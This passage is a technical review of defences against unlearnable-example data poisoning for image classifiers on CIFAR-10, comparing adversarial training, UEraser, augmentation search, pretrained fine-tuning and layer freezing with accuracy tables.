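Tao and colleagues also varied the trainer's budget against poisons with a Euclidean norm of 0.5. The best budget was about 0.4 for the misleading and helpful patterns, and a budget of about 0.1 removed most of the random pattern's effect. A budget that covers the whole poison is therefore sufficient for the guarantee, but a smaller one is often enough.

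### When the poison is larger than the trainer's budget

Zhu and colleagues approached the question from the poisoner's side. They call the poisoned images, together with every point within ρ of them, the adversarial training set. If a linear model can classify that whole set correctly, the trainer's search cannot remove the shortcut. Their Theorem 7 states that some class-wise poison with a budget of at most 4ρ achieves this, provided that

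exp(−dρ²/8) + exp(−d/50) ≤ 1/(2NC)

The theorem doesn't apply to CIFAR-10 at the usual budgets. For that dataset, the right-hand side of the condition is one in a million and the second exponential is negligible, so ρ must be at least 0.19, or about 48/255. The matching poison could change a pixel by 193/255, which is 24 times the standard budget and would ruin the pictures. With a realistic 8/255 poison and 2/255 defence, the condition would hold only for images with at least about 1.8 million values, equivalent to colour photographs about 770 pixels square. A small defence budget may still be unsafe for CIFAR-10, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

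Theorem 8 replaces the ratio of four with a fixed gap. Suppose a linear rule that uses the patterns as its weights works when the patterns are ±g. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the poisoner enlarges them to ±(g + ρ), the rule still works after any permitted change, because the extra ρ favours the correct class by at least as much as the change can favour a wrong one.

The formal guarantee again needs a very large gap, about 73/255 for CIFAR-10, but in practice this rule misclassified only 37 images with random patterns of ±8/255. The proof applies to each image separately, so if the poisoner doubled the pattern to ±16/255, the rule would still classify all the other images correctly after any change of up to 8/255 by the trainer (ignoring the clipping of pixel values to the valid range). Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a 16/255 poison defeated adversarial training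 at 8/255.

Their Theorem 9 gives a minimum size for a poison that makes a dataset linearly separable. Let μ₁ be a lower limit on a linear model's loss on clean data, and μ₂ an upper limit on its loss on poisoned data, including a penalty on large weights. If μ₁ is greater than μ₂, some pixel must change by at least μ₁/(2μ₂(C − 1)). With ten classes (C = 10), this is always more than 1/18, or about 14/255. Yet several 8/255 poisons make CIFAR-10 linearly separable, or very nearly so. Those poisons must violate the assumption that μ₁ exceeds μ₂, so the theorem does not set a useful limit for them.

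### Accuracy as the budget rises

Zhu and colleagues trained networks with adversarial budgets from 0 to 16/255 on three poisons with a budget of 8/255. They used no augmentation, which lowers all the figures:

| Adversarial budget | Sixteen regions (%) | Sample-wise error-minimising noise (%) | Robust error-minimising noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.86 | 10.09 | 25.30 |
| 1/255 | 24.32 | 10.01 | 24.92 |
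| 2/255 | 29.57 | 10.13 | 28.50 |
| 3/255 | 50.09 | 18.64 | 33.74 |
| 4/255 | 72.13 | 69.92 | 46.01 |
| 6/255 | 77.03 | 76.53 | 76.69 |
| 8/255 | 72.65 | 72.13 | 72.19 |
| 12/255 | 67.65 | 67.23 | 63.16 |
| 16/255 | 62.78 | 61.70 | 53.34 |

At 6/255 and 8/255, the three columns agree to within about half a point. The poisons no longer matter at these budgets, and adversarial training itself determines the accuracy. Larger budgets lower accuracy further because they let the adversarial search change the image more.

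Zhu and colleagues read the failure at 2/255 as confirmation of Theorem 7, because the poison is then four times as strong as the defence. The results are compatible with the theorem but can't confirm it, because its condition isn't met. They also attribute the success at 6/255 to the gap of 2/255 between poison and defence, which they say is too small to make the data separable. But the defence already works fairly well on the first two poisons at 4/255, where the gap is 4/255 and a linear model still fits more than 98% of images with either poison. Evidently, a shortcut that survives the search does not always dominate training. The theorem also covers only the rule that uses the patterns as weights, and that rule should do badly on coloured regions.

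### Why the one-pixel shortcut escapes

The one-pixel shortcut can change a pixel from black to white, a distance of 1 on the 0 to 1 scale. Adversarial training with a search limit of 8/255 covers only about 3% of that distance, so the clean image lies far outside the search region and the method's guarantee does not apply. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured 11.77% accuracy with adversarial training, slightly worse than with ordinary training. This may be because the search disrupts faint natural features but leaves the altered pixel easy to detect.

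Changing the region's shape works better than raising ρ to 1, which would bring the clean image back inside the region along with every other possible image, so the network could learn nothing. Tao and colleagues changed the shape for a dataset that places a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, where ordinary networks learn only the digit. With the digits randomised, an ordinarily trained VGG-16 scored 49.1%, no better than guessing between two classes. Adversarial training with a limit of 0.3 on every pixel scored 51.6%. When the search could change the digit freely but not the photograph, accuracy rose to 91.2%.

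The equivalent defence against the one-pixel shortcut would search over changes of any size to any single pixel. One of those changes restores the clean image, and none of them alters the rest of the picture. A trainer would have to suspect this kind of poison before using the defence, which Tao and colleagues did not test.

Cutout needs less computation. It blanks a random square in each training image, which sometimes hides the pixel altered by the one-pixel shortcut. Cai and colleagues report 61.68% accuracy with Cutout against this attack. It does little against patterns that cover the whole image, with accuracy of about 20% on both error-minimising noise and linearly separable synthetic patterns (LSP).

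### UEraser and the highest-loss augmentation

Augmentation can do the work of the adversarial search if the trainer picks the most damaging version of each image. UEraser, a method from 2023, does this with three kinds of distortion. One changes brightness and contrast in random cloud-like patches, one shuffles the colour channels, and one applies a randomly chosen standard operation such as a rotation. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, describe the procedure:

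1. Make several randomly augmented copies of each training image.
2. Compute the network's loss on every copy.
3. Train on the copy with the highest loss and discard the others.
4. After the early epochs (50 of 200 in their experiments), switch to one random copy per image.

A network that relies on the poison has a low loss wherever the pattern survives, so among distorted copies of an image, the one with the highest loss probably has a broken pattern. Shuffling the colours, for example, can make one class's coloured regions look more like another's. Since these distortions have no limit on how much they can change each pixel, they can also break patterns that are too large for ordinary adversarial training.

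The order of the distortions matters. Against error-minimising noise, Dang and colleagues cite 69.24% accuracy for a poor combination that applies the cloud-like patches before the colour shuffle, and 83.88% for the best combination, which shuffles the colours first and uses all three distortions.

### Noise from a two-layer network

Zhu and colleagues combine strong augmentation with adversarial noise that they compute only once:

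1. Train a two-layer network on the poisoned images with adversarial training.
2. For each image, find the small change that most raises this network's loss, and add it to the image.
3. Train a ResNet-18 on the results with random resized crops, flips, colour changes and random greyscale.

The idea comes from their detection test. If a small network can no longer fit the data easily, a large one should have no easy shortcut either. The table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Only the sixteen-region poison is class-wise.

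| Defence | Sixteen regions (%) | Sample-wise error-minimising noise (%) | Robust error-minimising noise (%) | Autoregressive (%) | Error-maximising noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.86 | 10.09 | 25.30 | 17.18 | 7.19 |
| Adversarial training | 85.78 | 84.00 | 81.06 | 85.25 | 84.75 |
| UEraser | 82.66 | 86.37 | 78.39 | 87.21 | 47.46 |
| Two-layer noise only | 56.35 | 10.72 | 25.69 | 14.57 | 28.74 |
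| Strong augmentation only | 77.20 | 75.62 | 79.21 | 75.81 | 56.96 |
| Noise and augmentation | 93.51 | 88.01 | 79.28 | 80.20 | 61.19 |

The 93.51% accuracy on sixteen regions is close to what ResNet-18 reaches on clean data, and about eight points higher than with adversarial training. This is probably because the images in a class share one pattern, so the change that most raises the small network's loss points roughly opposite to that pattern in every image, and adding it cancels much of the poison.

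Because the added noise depends on the label, noise much larger than the poison would leave a new class-wise pattern with the opposite sign, much as subtracting the class average does. The result may therefore depend on the noise and the poison being similar in size.

Zhu and colleagues describe strong augmentation alone as comparable to adversarial training, but in the table it is 2 to 28 points worse. Cai and colleagues report that the combination also does less well on two other poisons, with 64.34% on LSP and 78.83% on the one-pixel shortcut, compared with 88% for projection on both.

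### Searching for augmentations with gradients

UEraser's three distortions were a choice made by hand. Dang and colleagues propose a method that learns which distortions to use from a list of up to 18, including shears, colour inversions, blurring and greyscale:

1. Train a ResNet-18 on the poisoned images until it fits them, and then freeze it. This network now relies on the shortcut.
2. Build a chain of three stages. Each stage applies every distortion to the image and takes a weighted average of the results.
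3. Adjust the weights by gradient steps to raise the frozen network's loss, with a penalty for changing the picture too much.
4. Train a new network with UEraser's schedule. At each stage, draw a single distortion at random according to the learned weights.

The comparison below uses ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Random search draws from the same list of distortions without learning any weights. Dang and colleagues learned the weights on error-minimising noise and then applied them to every poison.

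| Training data | Gradient search (%) | Random search (%) | UEraser (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.57 | 94.78 | 91.93 |
| Error-minimising noise | 80.00 | 77.29 | 83.88 |
| Self-ensemble protection | 78.06 | 70.76 | 89.74 |
| Error-maximising noise | 80.00 | 77.29 | 88.39 |
| NTGA | 54.95 | 80.28 | 90.21 |
| Autoregressive | 22.10 | 48.01 | 89.36 |
| Deep-Confuse | 70.34 | 90.44 | 89.66 |

Gradient search gives accuracy 20 to 26 points lower than random search on the last three poisons. Weights that suit one shortcut seem to concentrate on distortions that leave other shortcuts intact. When Dang and colleagues learned new weights on NTGA data, accuracy there rose to 85.88%, higher than with random search but lower than with UEraser.

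Even the advantage on error-minimising noise is doubtful. It is 2.7 points with ResNet-18, but the methods are within 0.2 points of each other with the two other networks in the paper. The figures for error-maximising noise are the same as those for error-minimising noise in both search columns, which suggests a copying error.

Choosing the highest-loss copy appears to matter more than the gradient search. When the learned distortions were used with ordinary training, accuracy on clean images stayed near 25%. None of the poisons tested was clearly class-wise, so the experiments don't show how well gradient search would work against a single fixed pattern.

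### Starting from a pretrained network

Most poisoning experiments start from random weights, but many developers start from a network that someone else has trained on a large clean dataset. That network already has features for fur and wheels, so it can classify images with less reliance on a shortcut.

The table combines results from two papers that share several authors. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the last visual layers of CLIP, while *When Priors Backfire* fine-tuned all of a ResNet-18 that had been trained on ImageNet. The second column shows the results from *When Priors Backfire* for random initial weights, except the figure for clean data, which comes from Cai and colleagues.

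| Training data | Random start, CIFAR-10 (%) | CLIP, CIFAR-10 (%) | ImageNet start, CIFAR-10 (%) | ImageNet start, SVHN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.66 | 90.52 | 84.10 | 90.96 |
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42 | 90.19 | 61.82 | 37.55 |
| LSP | 13.54 | 90.44 | 54.20 | 38.91 |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.67 | 90.49 | 82.72 | 41.15 |
| Game-theoretic poison | 13.25 | 89.69 | 23.17 | 39.68 |
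| BAIT | 10.18 | – | 14.40 | 14.37 |

These four older poisons each lowered the accuracy of fine-tuned CLIP by less than one point, as did Provably Unlearnable Examples. All five results are well above CLIP's accuracy before fine-tuning, so it learned from the poisoned images. But most of its layers were frozen, which limited how much the poison could change the network.

Full fine-tuning protects much less reliably. The ImageNet network lost 22 points to error-minimising noise and 61 to the game-theoretic poison. Accuracy on SVHN's house numbers was even lower with three of the four older poisons, probably because ImageNet features are less useful for reading digits, but was higher with the game-theoretic poison. The ImageNet network also reached only 84.10% on clean CIFAR-10, ten points below a network trained from scratch.

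### Which layers to freeze

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, tested directly how freezing changes the result. They loaded pretrained weights into a ResNet-18, which has four main blocks, and froze different blocks while training the rest on poisoned CIFAR-10:

| Training data | Trained from scratch (%) | Last two blocks frozen (%) | First two blocks frozen (%) |
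|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.40 | 93.42 | 90.54 |
| Error-minimising noise | 18.47 | 43.15 | 64.93 |
| NTGA | 11.83 | 14.57 | 67.12 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 17.25 | 24.83 | 45.76 |
| Autoregressive | 13.91 | 12.41 | 79.27 |

Freezing the early blocks helps far more than freezing the late ones. The difference is largest for the autoregressive poison, which makes sense because a network detects that poison with small local filters in its early layers. Freezing those layers prevents the network from developing filters matched to the poison's rule.

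Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the early pretrained layers filtering out the perturbations. These layers respond mostly to the low frequencies that dominate natural images, while the perturbations have relatively more energy at middle and high frequencies. As evidence, the paper reports that clean and poisoned images produce nearly identical features in the early frozen layers, with a cosine similarity above 0.98.

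That similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. A ±8/255 pattern changes a typical CIFAR-10 image so little that the raw pixels of the clean and perturbed versions have a cosine similarity of about 0.998, yet a linear model can still detect the pattern in them. More convincing evidence is that the relative size of the perturbation grew from layer to layer in networks trained from scratch but shrank in the frozen pretrained ones. A smooth class-wise pattern, such as four coloured regions, should shrink less in the frozen networks, but the experiment did not include one.

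### Poisons made for pretrained networks

BAIT, from *When Priors Backfire*, is a class-wise poison made by alternating between two steps. The first step trains a pretrained network on correctly labelled images that carry their own class's pattern. The second adjusts the patterns so that the network classifies a picture of a cat with the truck pattern as a truck. A pattern that can override the picture in this way should still dominate when the network has already learned to recognise cats.

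The method makes the task harder over time by starting with the wrong class that the network ranks as most likely, then using random classes, and finally the least likely one. Using only the first stage gave 23.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 14.40% for all three.

BAIT adds one vector per class, so a linear model should be able to find the patterns and projection should remove most of them, as is usual for class-wise poisons. The paper's main experiments test augmentation and JPEG compression as defences, but not projection.

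Wang and colleagues first tried generating poisons with the same pretrained weights that the trainer would use. At best, this held accuracy to 28% with the early layers frozen, but accuracy rose to 45% or more when the trainer started from different weights. To avoid depending on one set of weights, their own method keeps the early-layer features of a poisoned image statistically similar to those of the clean one, so that the perturbation passes through and takes effect in later layers. They report that this keeps the data unlearnable even with frozen early layers. Each image gets its own perturbation, which also makes the poison harder to project away.

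### Retraining only the last layer

Someone who has already trained a network on poisoned data may be able to salvage it by fitting a new last layer to clean images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did this to find out what poisoned networks had learned. The method works only if the earlier layers have learned useful features.

With 5,000 clean images, the method failed against class-wise error-minimising noise, where its best test accuracy (34.09%) was lower than that achieved with an untrained network's features. It did better against class-wise random noise (66.79%), but only from an early checkpoint, because further training on the noise damaged the features. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues picked the best checkpoint by test accuracy, so a trainer who had to choose one with a small clean sample might do slightly worse.

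These figures are far below those of the other defences, even though most of those need no clean images. An ordinary network trained on the same 5,000 clean images would be a more demanding baseline than untrained features, but the paper does not report one.

### Computing cost and clean accuracy

The accuracies below are for ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10. The experiments used different settings, so small differences between rows mean little.

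| Method | Ordinary training (%) | With the method (%) | Extra computation | What the trainer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, three steps | 94.37 | 87.16 | About four times ordinary training | A rough idea of the poison's size |
| UEraser | – | 91.93 | Several copies of each image in early epochs, and long training | Nothing |
| Gradient-searched augmentation | – | 95.57 | One more network and a short search, then UEraser's schedule | Nothing |
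| Two-layer noise and augmentation | – | – | Adversarial training of a small network | A rough idea of the poison's size |
| Full fine-tuning from ImageNet | 94.66 | 84.10 | None | A pretrained network |
| Fine-tuning with two early blocks frozen | 93.40 | 90.54 | None | A pretrained network |

Dang and colleagues report that UEraser trains for 200 epochs, compared with 30 for ordinary training of the same network. Zhu and colleagues found that generating noise with a two-layer network was more than three times faster than with ResNet-18.

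The clean accuracy of Zhu and colleagues' method is unknown. Cai and colleagues list it as 92.76%, but Zhu and colleagues give the same figure for one of the poisons, transferable unlearnable examples, so it is probably a copying error.
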